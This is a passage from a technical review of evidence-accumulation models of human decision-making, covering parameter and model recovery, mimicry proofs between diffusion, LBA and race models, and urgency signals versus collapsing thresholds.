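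Within a single data set, the plausible values of v and a were almost perfectly correlated when errors were rare. Lüken and colleagues explain that the evidence then almost never reaches the wrong boundary, so both parameters must be estimated from response times alone, which depend mostly on the ratio of a to v. In the simplest diffusion model, the variance of decision times still helps separate the two parameters, because doubling both leaves the mean nearly unchanged but cuts the variance to about a quarter. Once drift rate can vary between trials, extra variability in drift rate can make up for the lost variance. This is probably why Lüken and colleagues found better recovery in versions without between-trial variability.

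The ratio v/a can be recovered even when the data contain no errors. But with an unbiased starting point and hardly any errors, the mean decision time is about a/2v, so the ratio measures little more than how quickly the participant decided.

In two further simulations, Lüken and colleagues added an experimental manipulation. Varying difficulty did not reduce the bias. The fitted drift rates correctly fell as the task became harder, but at low error rates their sizes were still wrong. Varying the emphasis on speed or accuracy reduced the bias for the DDM but not for the LBA. In that simulation, the instruction changed only the threshold, and the fitted model allowed only the threshold to change. A real instruction that also affected drift rate would not reduce the bias in the same way.

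A rougher analysis split simulated data sets into two groups, those with fast errors and those with slow errors. When errors were rare, it greatly overestimated the difference in drift rate between the groups. So low error rates can exaggerate an effect as well as obscure it.

Lüken and colleagues advise aiming for error rates of 15 to 35% with around 150 trials. With many trials, they recommend at least 5%, although 2% may be enough for the DDM. They advise against rates far above 35%, since performance close to chance is hard to interpret. The absolute number of errors probably matters most. A 5% error rate gives 60 errors in 1,200 trials, but only about two errors per condition in the flanker study of deaf youth, which had roughly 40 trials per condition.

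### Between-trial variability

In *Estimating across-trial variability parameters of the Diffusion Decision Model*, Boehm, Annis and colleagues (2018) simulated data sets from the full diffusion model. Nine teams of invited specialists estimated the model's three variability parameters with their preferred methods. For one data set, they had to estimate every parameter of a single participant from 3,000 trials, of which 468 were errors.

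The teams generally recovered the main parameters and the variability of non-decision time well. Their estimates of drift-rate variability were much less certain, with uncertainty intervals covering nearly half the range of values in published studies. Estimates of starting-point variability were often far off. Most methods without a hierarchical Bayesian prior estimated it to be close to zero when the true value was 0.2. Pooling data from 20 simulated participants reduced the uncertainty about drift-rate variability but did little to improve estimates of starting-point variability.

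The variability parameters are hard to estimate because changing them hardly changes the fit. Variability in drift rate also affects estimates of the main parameters. The teams that estimated more of it tended to estimate higher drift rates and, for the single participant, a higher threshold, although these correlations come from only a handful of fits. Boehm and colleagues suggest that researchers who care only about the main parameters can set the variabilities to zero. They call comparisons of the variability parameters between people notoriously unreliable. Comparisons between conditions within one person can work better, because the other parameters can stay the same.

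### Leak and inhibition

Since the difference between the two accumulators in the leaky competing accumulator (LCA) depends only on w − k, a fit has to separate inhibition w from leak k through the total activity Y₁ + Y₂, which affects behaviour because each accumulator has its own boundary to reach. Adding the model's two equations gives

d(Y₁ + Y₂) = [μ₁ + μ₂ − (k + w)(Y₁ + Y₂)] dt + noise

The total therefore settles at (μ₁ + μ₂)/(k + w). Suppose k and w are both 2 per second and the inputs are 5 and 3, so the total settles at 2. If k and w rise to 4 and the inputs to 9 and 7, the total still settles at 2, the difference between the inputs is still 2, and the difference between the accumulators behaves exactly as before. The two circuits differ only in that the second circuit's total fluctuates less and settles twice as fast, over about an eighth of a second instead of a quarter. These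 differences will have at most a faint effect on choices and response times.

The simulations in *Parameter recovery for the Leaky Competing Accumulator model* (2017) showed strong trade-offs between accumulation rate, leak and inhibition, and the parameters were extremely difficult to recover accurately. Recovery is also hard because no formula gives the probability of the data under the model, so fitting has to rely on simulation. The paper recommends using very large data sets and restricting the parameters where possible.

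One restriction is to drop the leak. Wang's *Measuring Inhibition Using Evidence Accumulation Models* investigates whether inhibition becomes recoverable when the model has no leak. Even if it does, the estimate is accurate only if participants have no leak either. If a participant has a leak of 2 and inhibition of 3, the model without leak needs an inhibition of about 1 to match the difference process, so it would give a precise estimate that is about 2 too low.

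Changing the stimulus may improve recovery more than restricting the model does. In *A parameter recovery assessment of a wide class of evidence accumulation models*, Murrow and Holmes include a simpler model with one leaky total. They note that the leak can be difficult to recover, and simulate it under both a constant and a changing stimulus. A changing stimulus might be a grid of flashing pixels that switches from 55% blue to 55% orange during a trial. Someone with a strong leak has lost most of the early blue evidence by the time of the switch, so the orange evidence outweighs it sooner. Under a constant stimulus, the old and new evidence favour the same answer, so losing some of the old looks much like gathering evidence more slowly.

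### Learning rate and inverse temperature

In reinforcement-learning models, the learning rate α and the inverse temperature β can be separated in principle, but short experiments often fail to separate them. Reward sensitivity and β cannot be separated even in principle.

Suppose reward sensitivity is 1, both options start with a value of zero, and a person keeps choosing the first option and receiving a reward of 1. After n rewards, that option's value is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. When α and n are small, this is close to nα, so choices depend mainly on the product αβ. The table shows the probability of choosing the first option again for a slow learner who chooses consistently and a faster learner who chooses more randomly.

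| Rewards so far | α = 0.1, β = 6 | α = 0.2, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.758 | 0.746 |
| 5 | 0.921 | 0.883 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.951 |

After two rewards, it would take about 6,000 choices at that point to separate the two people by two standard errors. After 20 rewards, it would take about 100. By then both people have nearly finished learning, and the randomness that remains in their choices reflects β. Knowing β makes it possible to estimate α from how quickly their choices reached that level of randomness.

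If the experimenter swaps the better option every few trials, learning never settles, and errors in the estimates of α and β tend to go in opposite directions. A patient group that chooses more randomly may then appear to learn faster. Recovery simulations with the planned sequence of rewards can show whether the blocks are long enough. Adding response times could also help, because in some models the difference in learned value sets the drift rate, so both the choice and the response time on each trial carry information about that difference.

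### Hierarchical priors

Hierarchical Bayesian methods estimate everyone's parameters together, on the assumption that they come from a common group distribution. Each person's estimate moves towards the group average, and moves further when that person's data are less informative. In the simplest case, where everything is normally distributed, the weight on the person's own estimate is

(variance between people) / (variance between people + error variance)

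Suppose thresholds average 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.02 between people, and the estimation error for one participant also has a standard deviation of 0.02. The hierarchical estimate then weights the participant's own data and the group mean equally, so if the data alone give a threshold of 0.18, the hierarchical estimate is 0.16. Pulling estimates toward the mean reduces the average error across many people, because extreme estimates are often extreme by chance, but it adds bias for someone who really is unusually cautious.

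When the data contain almost no information about a parameter, the weight on the data falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the prior. Starting-point variability in the study by Boehm and colleagues is close to this case. The hierarchical Bayesian fits got nearer to the true value than the others, and Boehm and colleagues attribute this mostly to priors based on a survey of published estimates. They had also based the true values on that survey, so the priors were likely to pull the estimates towards the true values. Researchers can't be sure of this with a real participant. One team initially used a prior with the wrong scale for drift-rate variability, and its estimate was far from the true value until the team corrected the mistake.

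Boehm and colleagues recommend plotting the prior and the resulting estimate together, and repeating the fit with other reasonable priors. If the estimate changes with the prior, the data did not determine it. Lüken and colleagues fitted each simulated participant separately and leave open whether hierarchical methods could recover the parameters from experiments with few errors.

### Neural-network estimators

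Neural networks can now fit these models. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The researcher draws many sets of parameter values from a prior, simulates data from each, and trains a network to predict a probability distribution over the parameters from the data. Training takes time, but the trained network can fit a new data set almost instantly. The method needs only simulated data from the model, so it can fit the LCA without a formula for the probability of the data. It does not remove the other obstacle to fitting the LCA, the trade-offs between leak, inhibition and accumulation rate.

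A network trained for an experiment with three conditions usually cannot handle one with four. *Divide-and-Conquer* solves this problem for the diffusion model by training a network on pairs of conditions, then splitting larger data sets into such pairs and combining the results. In simulations with 100 to 500 trials per condition, this method was as accurate as conventional Bayesian fitting and required several orders of magnitude less computation.

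In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) go further with CogFormerV2, a single network that covers more than 14.6 billion versions of three families of accumulation model. Training took about a day and 192 million simulated data sets. On 1,000 randomly chosen versions, recovery was accurate on average, and the network's stated uncertainty was about right. The variability of drift rate remained hard to recover in some versions, as it had been for the nine teams in 2018.

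A network may recover parameters poorly because the data contain too little information or because it fails to extract the information they contain. Huang and colleagues found examples of both. After extra training on the LBA, CogFormerV2 had a typical error of 0.134 on a normalised scale, against 0.076 for networks each trained on one version of the model, so the data held information that CogFormerV2 had failed to extract. They also tried a diffusion model in which people give less weight to the option they are not looking at. Neither a network built for that model nor one reusing part of CogFormerV2 could recover the size of this reduction, which suggests that the simulated design yielded too little information to estimate it. The two causes are hard to tell apart without a second network for comparison, and Huang and colleagues say there is no general method for doing so.

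This speed may be most useful for planning, because a researcher can run recovery simulations for dozens of possible designs before testing anyone. In the simulations by Huang and colleagues, going from 200 to 1,000 trials cut the error by 31 to 40%, which a researcher can weigh against an extra hour of a participant's time.

### Data from a different process

In all of these simulations, researchers fitted the same model that had generated the data. Real participants' data may not come from the fitted model, so Lüken and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what real data would allow. Networks have the same problem. Deistler and colleagues warn that inference can go badly wrong when no setting of the simulator produces data resembling the observations, and Huang and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of a fit from the adequacy of the model.

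In the earlier example, a participant's noise rose after a bad night's sleep, so the fitted drift rate and threshold fell when the true ones had not. A researcher who checks this analysis with a recovery study will fix s at 0.10 both when simulating the data and when fitting them. With enough trials, recovery will be almost perfect, but the two estimates for that participant will still be wrong. More simulations of this kind would not reveal the error, because they all keep the noise constant.

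## Proofs that different models can predict the same data

Comparing a model with its rivals might reveal a process that recovery studies miss, but only if the rivals predict different data. Researchers have proved that some rival models predict the same data, or can do so once an assumption is relaxed.

### Matching any data by choosing the drift rates

*Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* (Jones and Dzhafarov, 2014) gives the most general proof, which covers diffusion models and linear ballistic accumulator (LBA) models. Both let the drift rate vary randomly from trial to trial, and researchers usually assume that it follows a normal distribution. Jones and Dzhafarov showed that if this distribution can take any form, either class of model can exactly match any pattern of response probabilities and response-time distributions.

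The core step needs only one accumulator, with no noise within the trial, a starting point of 0 and a threshold of 1. At a drift rate of d, the accumulator reaches the threshold after 1/d seconds. If the rate is 2 on half the trials and 1 on the other half, half the responses take 0.5 s and the other half take 1 s. We can also work out the drift rates from the decision times. If 20% of decisions take 0.4 s, 50% take 0.5 s and 30% take 0.8 s, then rates of 2.5, 2 and 1.25 in the same proportions reproduce them. For a smooth distribution of decision times with density f, the required density of drift rates is f(1/d)/d². This works for a distribution of any shape, including shapes that no experiment has produced.

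With a second accumulator, the model can also reproduce the choices. On a trial that should end in a left response after T seconds, the left accumulator gets a rate of 1/T and the right accumulator a rate of 0. The frequency of each response is then set by how often each pair of rates occurs.

A diffusion model without noise needs only one rate per trial, because the sign of the rate determines the choice. The first participant in the earlier examples starts 0.07 away from each boundary. A correct decision that takes 0.42 s requires a rate of 0.167, and an error that takes the same time requires −0.167.

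Jones and Dzhafarov also translated both classes of model into a framework named after Grice, in which evidence grows in a fixed way and the threshold is random. In the Grice version of the first example, the accumulator always climbs at 1 per second, and the threshold is 0.5 on half the trials and 1 on the rest. The response times are again 0.5 s and 1 s. So the spread of response times alone does not show whether people vary in how fast they gather evidence or in how much they require.

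The Grice framework can also reproduce any data, which makes it useful as a common language for comparing models. Jones and Dzhafarov translated the standard models into this framework, kept their usual assumptions, and found that the models necessarily predict only a few simple properties of data.

### What the proof requires

The theorem does not apply to the models that researchers usually fit. The standard LBA assumes a normal distribution of drift rates, which cannot produce responses only at exactly 0.5 s and 1 s, so data like that would refute it. The proof drops the normality assumption and allows a different distribution of rates for every stimulus.

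For the diffusion model, within-trial noise must also be allowed to become as small as the fit requires. This noise spreads out the response times even when every trial has the same drift rate. If it were fixed at a substantial level, no choice of drift rates could make every decision take exactly 0.5 s.

The remaining requirement concerns selective influence, the assumption that an experimental manipulation changes only the parameter it is meant to change. According to Jones and Dzhafarov, such assumptions, including the usual one that the threshold is constant across levels of difficulty, do not restrict the general models at all. In the example, the threshold can stay at 1 for every stimulus because a new set of drift rates will reproduce whatever response times each stimulus produces.

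Jones and Dzhafarov found one exception, the assumption that telling people to hurry does not change their drift rates. In the noise-free example, halving the threshold while keeping the rates at 2 and 1 must halve the response times, from 0.5 s and 1 s to 0.25 s and 0.5 s. If the hurried responses take 0.3 s and 0.4 s instead, this version of the model is wrong. They consider the assumption theoretically questionable.

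### Are the distributions part of the theory?

Researchers had traditionally regarded the distributional assumptions of these models as implementation details. Jones and Dzhafarov concluded that the models' explanatory content comes from those assumptions and not from their structure. Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown (2014), in *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models*, rejected this conclusion. They found the theorem unsurprising, because a model with infinitely flexible distributions can fit any data. They thought this was why nobody had proposed such a model in over half a century of work on decision making. They still credited Jones and Dzhafarov with showing that some assumptions need more scrutiny.

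They are right that the actual models are still falsifiable despite the theorem. Similarly, we can test whether data fall on a straight line even though a sufficiently flexible curve can pass through any set of points. But when a model fits well, we can still fairly ask which of its assumptions account for the fit.

This can be hard to decide, as with the long right tail of response-time distributions. If an accumulator with a threshold of 1 has rates of 2.5, 2 and 1.5 equally often, its response times are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.67 s. The rates are evenly spaced, but the slow response is further from the middle than the fast one, which is the start of a right tail. If the slowest rate is 1.67 instead, the times are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 s, with no tail. The LBA therefore predicts the tail from its structure and a symmetric distribution of rates together, and neither is enough alone.

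A model's failure counts against the theory if the normal distribution is part of that theory, but if the distribution is only a convenience, a researcher can replace it and keep the rest. At least for drift rates, there is a reason to treat it as part of the theory. Smith (2023), in *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited*, describes an argument, going back to Gauss and the psychologist Gustav Fechner, that a measurement combining many elements, each with its own independent error, will be normally distributed. A drift rate that depends on many noisy neurons should therefore be roughly normal. A comparable reason is harder to find for the uniform distribution from which the full diffusion model draws the starting point.

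### A diffusion model without diffusion

Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014), in *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, objected that the general models drop the diffusion model's assumptions about variability and keep only its architecture. In such a model, evidence can grow deterministically on each trial.

About 80% of the first participant's decisions are correct, and the decision times have a standard deviation of 0.33 s. In this version of the model, noise within the trial causes every error and all the spread in decision times. Without the noise, every decision would be correct and take exactly 0.70 s. The noise-free version can match the same data only if the drift rate varies widely between trials and points the wrong way on 20% of them.

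Smith argues that the noise also explains why people accumulate evidence at all. He starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's 1956 question of how a brain made of unreliable neurons can compute reliably. The solution is to combine many noisy signals, either across neurons or over time. Early experiments by Swets and colleagues suggest that people combine them over time. When a brief stimulus appeared repeatedly, discrimination improved with the square root of the number of presentations, so it was about twice as good with four presentations as with one. This improvement is expected if people add up independent noisy samples.

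A decision-maker with no noise within the trial would gain nothing by waiting, because if the starting point is fixed, the accumulator that leads after a hundredth of a second will also win. Smith concludes that models should be judged mainly by their ability to solve von Neumann's problem.

Smith's argument is a good reason to take the diffusion model more seriously as a theory than its noise-free counterpart. It is weaker evidence about a particular participant, because a brain could remove most of its noise by averaging across neurons, and a person may wait longer than is useful. Researchers who accept the argument still have to work out how much of the variability in a given experiment arises within trials and how much arises between them.

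### How much the constraints restore

Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, returned to the dispute and restored several of the missing restrictions. He required drift rates to stay the same when people hurried, and their distribution to have a single peak. He also defended the original proof's allowances, because several recent applications had dropped the assumption that hurrying does not change drift rates, and the diffusion model had never specified a minimum amount of diffusion. But he wanted to know how flexible the models would be without these allowances.

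Jones focused on variability in the starting point, which many researchers had considered essential for fitting data. He proved that the standard LBA is formally equivalent to a more general LBA with a fixed starting point and a suitably chosen distribution of drift rates. The same holds for the diffusion model as diffusion becomes negligible. For larger amounts of diffusion, he relied on simulations based on real data, in which a model with no starting-point variability closely mimicked the standard model, even when both had equally strong diffusion.

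Boehm and colleagues found that starting-point variability is hard to estimate from simulated data, and Jones's result implies that even a precise estimate would depend on the assumed distribution of drift rates. A reported difference between groups in starting-point variability could therefore reflect a difference in their drift rates.

His result covers one parameter and does not make every conclusion from the models equally doubtful. Other constraints can also restore predictions without specifying a full distribution. For instance, a researcher might assume only that a harder stimulus lowers the drift rate by the same amount on every trial. In the noise-free example, lowering rates of 2 and 1 by 0.5 changes the response times from 0.5 s and 1 s to 0.67 s and 2 s. Slow responses must slow down much more than fast ones, whatever the shape of the original distribution, so data showing the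 opposite pattern would refute the assumption. But this is still an assumption about how drift rates vary, which supports Jones and Dzhafarov's point that the models' predictions depend largely on such assumptions.

Dropping the between-trial variability is a more drastic option. The proof relies on letting the distribution of parameters across trials take any form, so it does not apply to a race between noisy accumulators whose parameters never vary. Models of other kinds could still mimic such a race.

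### Races and moving thresholds

The diffusion model, the LBA and the leaky competing accumulator (LCA) are all sequential-sampling models, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. *On mimicry among sequential sampling models* (Khodadadi and Townsend, 2015) examined how far such models can mimic each other. Two mathematical arguments show how easily mimicry can arise when the threshold can change during a trial.

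The first concerns races. Imagine a system with a single timer that is equally likely to go off at any moment, at an average rate of 4 times per second. When it goes off, the system picks the left response with probability 0.75 and the right response otherwise. There is no competition between the options at all. Now imagine two independent timers, a left one with a rate of 3 per second and a right one with a rate of 1 per second, where the first to go off determines the response. Both systems produce a left response at time t with the probability density

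3 × exp(−4t)

and a right response with the density exp(−4t). Their choices and response times are identical, so no amount of data could show whether the options race.

Real response rates rise and fall over a trial, but the same method works. For each moment, the researcher calculates the rate of left responses among the trials that have not yet ended, assigns that rate to the left timer, and does the same for the right timer. The resulting race reproduces the original data even if the process that generated them involved inhibition between the options or only one running total.

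The second step turns each timer into an accumulator. In a noise-free accumulator, a suitable distribution of drift rates can produce any distribution of finishing times. In a noisy accumulator with a fixed drift rate, a suitable moving threshold can do the same, under fairly mild mathematical conditions. To make many trials end at around 0.5 s, for example, the threshold drops towards the accumulated evidence at that time. Together, the two steps produce a race between independent diffusion processes that can reproduce the predictions of a very wide range of other models.

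*Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* applies the same idea to a diffusion model with a single total of evidence. It gives a numerical method for finding the moving boundaries that would produce a given set of choices and response times, and uses it to make a diffusion model equivalent to an accumulator model. A researcher who allows boundaries of any shape therefore cannot use the fit to choose between a single total of evidence and a separate total for each option.

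The shape of the boundaries therefore needs its own justification. A moderate collapse is intuitively justified because it ends decisions in a reasonable time when a stimulus favours neither response. With constant boundaries, some of these decisions would take extremely long, even though waiting cannot help. This argument does not support a boundary that rises and falls repeatedly just to fit the data.

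Restricting the boundaries makes the model testable again. Under the conditions of Fudenberg and colleagues' proof, for example, the accuracy of responses at each moment determines the shape of the boundaries, and the response times must then be consistent with that shape.

### Urgency gating and collapsing thresholds

*Of monkeys and men* describes the two usual ways of implementing a decision criterion that changes within a trial. With a collapsing threshold, people accept weaker evidence as the trial goes on. Urgency gating has a similar effect, but it keeps the threshold fixed and multiplies the evidence by a signal that grows over time.

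Smith and Ratcliff (2021), in *Modeling Evidence Accumulation Decision Processes Using Integral Equations*, derived the response-time predictions of both models and used them to find conditions under which the two are equivalent. Smith and Ratcliff (2025) give a specific case in a book chapter, where a linearly growing urgency signal is equivalent to boundaries that collapse hyperbolically.

The basic transformation is a division. Let X(t) be the total evidence, measured from the midpoint between the boundaries, and let U(t) be the urgency signal, which starts at 1 and is always positive. If the fixed boundaries are at A and −A, the person chooses the first option as soon as

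U(t)X(t) ≥ A

Dividing by U(t) gives

X(t) ≥ A / U(t)

The second line describes a process with a moving boundary and no urgency. The lower boundary changes in the same way. If U(t) = 1 + bt, the boundaries follow the hyperbola ±A/(1 + bt).

For the first participant, A is half of 0.14, or 0.07. With b = 2, urgency has doubled by half a second and tripled by one second, so the equivalent boundary falls from 0.07 to 0.035 and then to 0.023. An evidence total of 0.035 at half a second triggers a response in both models, because urgency doubles the total to 0.07 in one and the boundary has fallen to 0.035 in the other.

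The two versions look less alike as equations of motion. If X follows the diffusion model and Y = UX is the amplified total, then

dY = [Uv + (U′/U)Y] dt + Us dW

where U′ is the speed at which urgency grows. Y has a drift and a noise level that both increase with time, and an extra term that pushes it away from the midpoint. A researcher who saw only this equation might conclude that the system amplifies its own activity. Yet Y reaches a fixed boundary at exactly the moment when an ordinary diffusion reaches a collapsing one.

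The same result also follows from an integral equation. To be beyond a boundary at a given time, the evidence must have first crossed a boundary at some earlier moment and then moved from there to its current position. Adding up the probabilities over all possible earlier moments gives an equation for the distribution of first-crossing times, which are the decision times. Multiplying the evidence and the boundaries by the same factor does not change any of these probabilities, so the equation has the same solution for both models.

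### When the equivalence fails

The simple equivalence with a collapsing threshold holds when urgency multiplies the accumulated total, including evidence from early in the trial, as in the division above. It doesn't hold if urgency instead multiplies each new piece of evidence before accumulation, because early evidence then never gets the later boost, and dividing by urgency no longer gives an ordinary running total. With a steady input of 0.10 per second, no noise and the same urgency signal, the first arrangement reaches 0.07 after 0.39 s and the second after 0.47 s.

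The two models must also accumulate evidence in the same way. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* covers the urgency-gating model in the form its proponents favour, in which evidence passes through a low-pass filter with a short time constant. The filter keeps a rough average of recent evidence, and the influence of older evidence quickly fades. Dividing by urgency then gives a collapsing threshold on this filtered evidence, whereas the diffusion model accumulates all the evidence without loss.

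Matching the average evidence in the two models does not remove this difference. A filter that loses evidence at a rate of 5 per second has a memory of about a fifth of a second. Once it settles, its average is v/5, and multiplying by an urgency signal of 5t gives an average of vt, the same as in a diffusion process without boundaries. But the standard deviation of the multiplied evidence grows in proportion to t, whereas that of the diffusion grows with the square root of t. With noise of 0.10, the standard deviation after 1.6 s is 0.25 for the multiplied evidence and 0.13 for the diffusion.

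If the starting point is biased, the equivalent boundaries converge on the midpoint when urgency multiplies the bias along with the evidence, and on the starting point when it multiplies only the evidence gathered since the trial began. If the urgency signal varies randomly from trial to trial, the matching threshold has to vary with it.

Studies that compare falling thresholds with urgency signals can easily end up comparing shapes of change over time instead. A threshold that falls in a straight line and reaches zero after 2 s corresponds to an accelerating urgency signal, 1/(1 − t/2), which is 1.33 after 0.5 s, 2 after 1 s and 4 after 1.5 s. If a researcher fits two models with the same accumulation process, one with a linear threshold and one with a linear urgency signal, and the second fits better, the result is evidence about the shape of the change but not about whether the brain amplifies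 evidence or lowers a threshold, because a hyperbolic threshold would have fitted just as well.

### What equivalence means for a claim about mechanism

A researcher who finds strong evidence for a collapsing threshold can say that less accumulated evidence was enough to trigger a response later in the trial. This is a substantive claim about the algorithm, and it is equally true if an urgency signal multiplied the evidence. The fit does not support the further claim that the threshold fell while the evidence kept its original strength.

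It also matters whether the models match on every trial or only in their overall distributions. When people respond at the moment they are ready, a noise-free model with freely chosen drift rates can reproduce the first participant's choices and response times, including the accuracy of 0.802. If the experimenter instead demands an answer after only 0.1 s of accumulation, the diffusion model predicts an accuracy of about 0.62, because noise still has a large influence. The noise-free model predicts 0.80, because its evidence points in the final direction from the start. Defenders of the noise-free model could explain a lower accuracy by adding noise to the forced response, but only after seeing a result that the diffusion model had predicted.

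Changing the stimulus cannot distinguish a collapsing threshold from an urgency signal that multiplies the same accumulated total, X(t). Given the same noise, the two models produce the same choice and response time on every trial, whatever the stimulus. Reversing the dots or removing them early, for example, changes X(t) in the same way in both models. Only measuring or intervening on the amplified evidence or the threshold could show which of the two changes.

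## Comparing rival models on the same data

Most rival models are not exactly equivalent, so enough data of the right kind would distinguish them. Researchers use model recovery to check whether a particular experiment provides such data. They simulate data sets from each model, fit every model to every data set, and count how often the comparison picks the model that generated the data.

### Reading a recovery table

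As in a parameter-recovery study, the simulations should match the planned experiment. They should also use the rule that will pick the winner in the real analysis. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 data sets from model A and 100 from model B, with these results:

| True model | Comparison picks A | Comparison picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 60 |

Each row shows how often the comparison finds a model when that model is true. With real data, the researcher knows which model won but not which is true, and so needs the columns, which show how often each model's wins are correct. A is the true model in 90 of its 130 wins (69%), and B in 60 of its 70 (86%). A win for B is therefore stronger evidence, even though the comparison recovers A more often, because A also wins on many of the data sets generated by B.

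These percentages hold only if the two models were equally likely to begin with. If earlier work suggests that only one person in five uses A, then among 100 people, A wins for 18 of the 20 who use it and for 32 of the 80 who use B. A win for A is then correct in only 18 of 50 cases, or 36%.

The table can also correct a count of winners, since A would win for about 8 of 20 participants even if nobody used it. If a fraction p of people use A, its expected share of wins is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p). When A wins for 14 of the 20, a share of 0.7, the estimate of p is therefore 0.6 rather than 0.7.

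None of this helps if both models are wrong. One of them will still win.

### Penalties and close fits

Researchers usually compare models with a score that balances fit against the number of parameters. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is k ln(n) − 2 ln(L), where k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the highest likelihood the model can give the data. Lower scores are better, and researchers often treat a difference of 10 as strong support for the lower-scoring model. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces k ln(n) with 2k. Both penalties depend on the number of parameters, but two models with the same number can differ greatly in the range of data they can fit.

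Donkin, Shiffrin and colleagues (2010), in *Does micro-variability make models more complex?*, simulated 3,200 data sets from the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA) and 3,200 from a slightly simplified diffusion model. The LBA matched the diffusion model's data more closely than the diffusion model matched the LBA's. With only 20 trials per condition, the LBA fit better than the diffusion model on almost one in ten of the data sets the diffusion model had generated, while the diffusion model fit better on fewer than one in 200 of the LBA's. Penalizing the models for their number of parameters could not have corrected this imbalance, because both had seven.

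A close fit does not remove the need for model recovery either. In these simulations, both models' predictions looked close to the data regardless of which model had generated the data, so a researcher who fitted only the wrong model would have had little reason to doubt it.

Donkin and colleagues also compared the LBA with a diffusion model whose non-decision time varied between trials, using 200 trials per condition. The wrong model was selected more often in some designs than in others.

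| Design | LBA wins on diffusion data | Diffusion model wins on LBA data |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels of difficulty | 6% | 10% |
| Three levels of difficulty, each with low and high caution | 0% | 0.8% |

The second design had twice as many trials, but doubling the trials had made little difference in the simplified version. A more likely reason is that the threshold works differently in the two models. In a noisy process, some responses finish early wherever the boundaries are, whereas in the LBA a higher threshold delays even the fastest responses. At a speed of 1 per second, raising the threshold by 0.1 adds 0.1 seconds to each response.

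Even if the diffusion model or the LBA fit clearly better, that would not show that within-trial noise was the reason, because the diffusion model also has one running total where the LBA has two accumulators. A cleaner test would compare a race model with noise to the same model without it. *The Tweedledum and Tweedledee of dynamic decisions* describes noiseless accumulation as the special case in which the noise is zero.

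### When the diffusion model and the LBA lead to the same conclusion

Choosing between two models matters less if both lead to the same psychological conclusion. In *Diffusion versus linear ballistic accumulation*, Donkin, Brown and colleagues (2011) examined whether the diffusion model and the LBA do so by simulating data from each model and fitting the other model to them. Changes in drift rate or non-decision time in one model appeared as changes in the same parameter in the other. Changes in threshold did not correspond as directly.

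The real data were more reassuring, because when experimenters had tried to change people's caution, the two models tended to agree closely about the effect. Donkin and colleagues concluded that real changes in caution correspond closely, but not perfectly, to changes in the threshold in either model. They also concluded that the choice of model is unlikely to affect conclusions drawn from real data.

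Heathcote and Hayes, in a later paper with the same main title, were less confident. They noted that threshold and non-decision time can trade off when a researcher fits one model to data generated by the other, so a drop in caution could look partly like faster movement. Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*, reported that earlier disagreements were mainly about the effects of practice, which may well change several parameters at once. They found further differences in a task where people try to maximise their reward, especially when the stimuli are hard to tell apart.

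The standard LBA also has a problem with measuring caution. According to *Same model, different conclusions*, differences in its threshold between conditions are practically unidentifiable, apparently because the threshold trades off with the overall drift rate of the accumulators. Without head starts, accumulators with a threshold of 1 and speeds of 2 and 1 finish after 0.5 s and 1 s. Raising the threshold to 1.25 changes these times to 0.625 s and 1.25 s, and so does cutting the speeds to 1.6 and 0.8 while leaving the threshold at 1. With head starts, the two changes have different effects, but the difference is small.

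Constraining the overall drift rate solves the problem, but this assumes that hurrying does not change the total rate at which people accumulate evidence. So if a harder stimulus lowers the drift rate in one model, a researcher can reasonably expect the same in the other. A reported change in caution is worth checking by fitting the other model and looking at which LBA drift rates were free to vary.

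### Do thresholds collapse?

*Revisiting the Evidence for Collapsing Boundaries and Urgency Signals in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) is a large comparison of fixed and collapsing thresholds, using data from people and monkeys in three kinds of task. Fixed thresholds did better overall, but the result seemed to depend on details such as how much the participants had practised. Monkeys usually train for far longer than human volunteers, so an apparent difference between species may be partly due to practice.

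Slow errors are one reason to suspect a collapsing threshold. If people accept weaker evidence late in a trial, late responses will be less accurate, and errors will be slower than correct answers on average. But drift rates that vary between trials also make errors slow.

A falling threshold is easy to confuse with a drift rate that varies across trials. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.14 with noise of 0.10, but the drift rate is 0.15 on half the trials and 0.05 on the other half. Trials with the higher drift rate tend to finish early and are mostly correct, so the late responses come mainly from trials with the lower one. Accuracy is 79% among responses that take 0.2 s of decision time and 71% among those that take 2 s. A researcher who assumed a single drift rate of 0.10, and used the formula from Fudenberg and colleagues to work out the threshold from accuracy at each moment, would find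 that the threshold fell from 0.133 to 0.088, even though it was constant.

Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *The computations that support simple decision-making*, compared the diffusion model with the urgency-gating model, in which decisions depend mostly on the latest evidence. Both the broad patterns and the fine details of their data favoured the diffusion model, which suggests that evidence accumulates without much decay. This does not show that the decision threshold was constant, because a threshold can collapse over time even if the accumulated evidence does not decay.

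Some of the support for urgency in monkeys comes from neural activity. Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, cite earlier work in which activity in the lateral intraparietal area best matched an accumulation process whose gain changed over time. In their own study of six people, they let the threshold collapse when fitting full response-time distributions, partly to account for slow errors. They did this to estimate the quality of the evidence more accurately, not to test whether thresholds collapse.

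A fixed threshold remains a reasonable first assumption for human volunteers in ordinary laboratory tasks. A better fit from a collapsing-threshold model is weak evidence that the threshold collapses, unless the fixed-threshold model included variable drift rates and a recovery study showed that the two models could be distinguished under that experimental design.

### Signs of accumulation without accumulation

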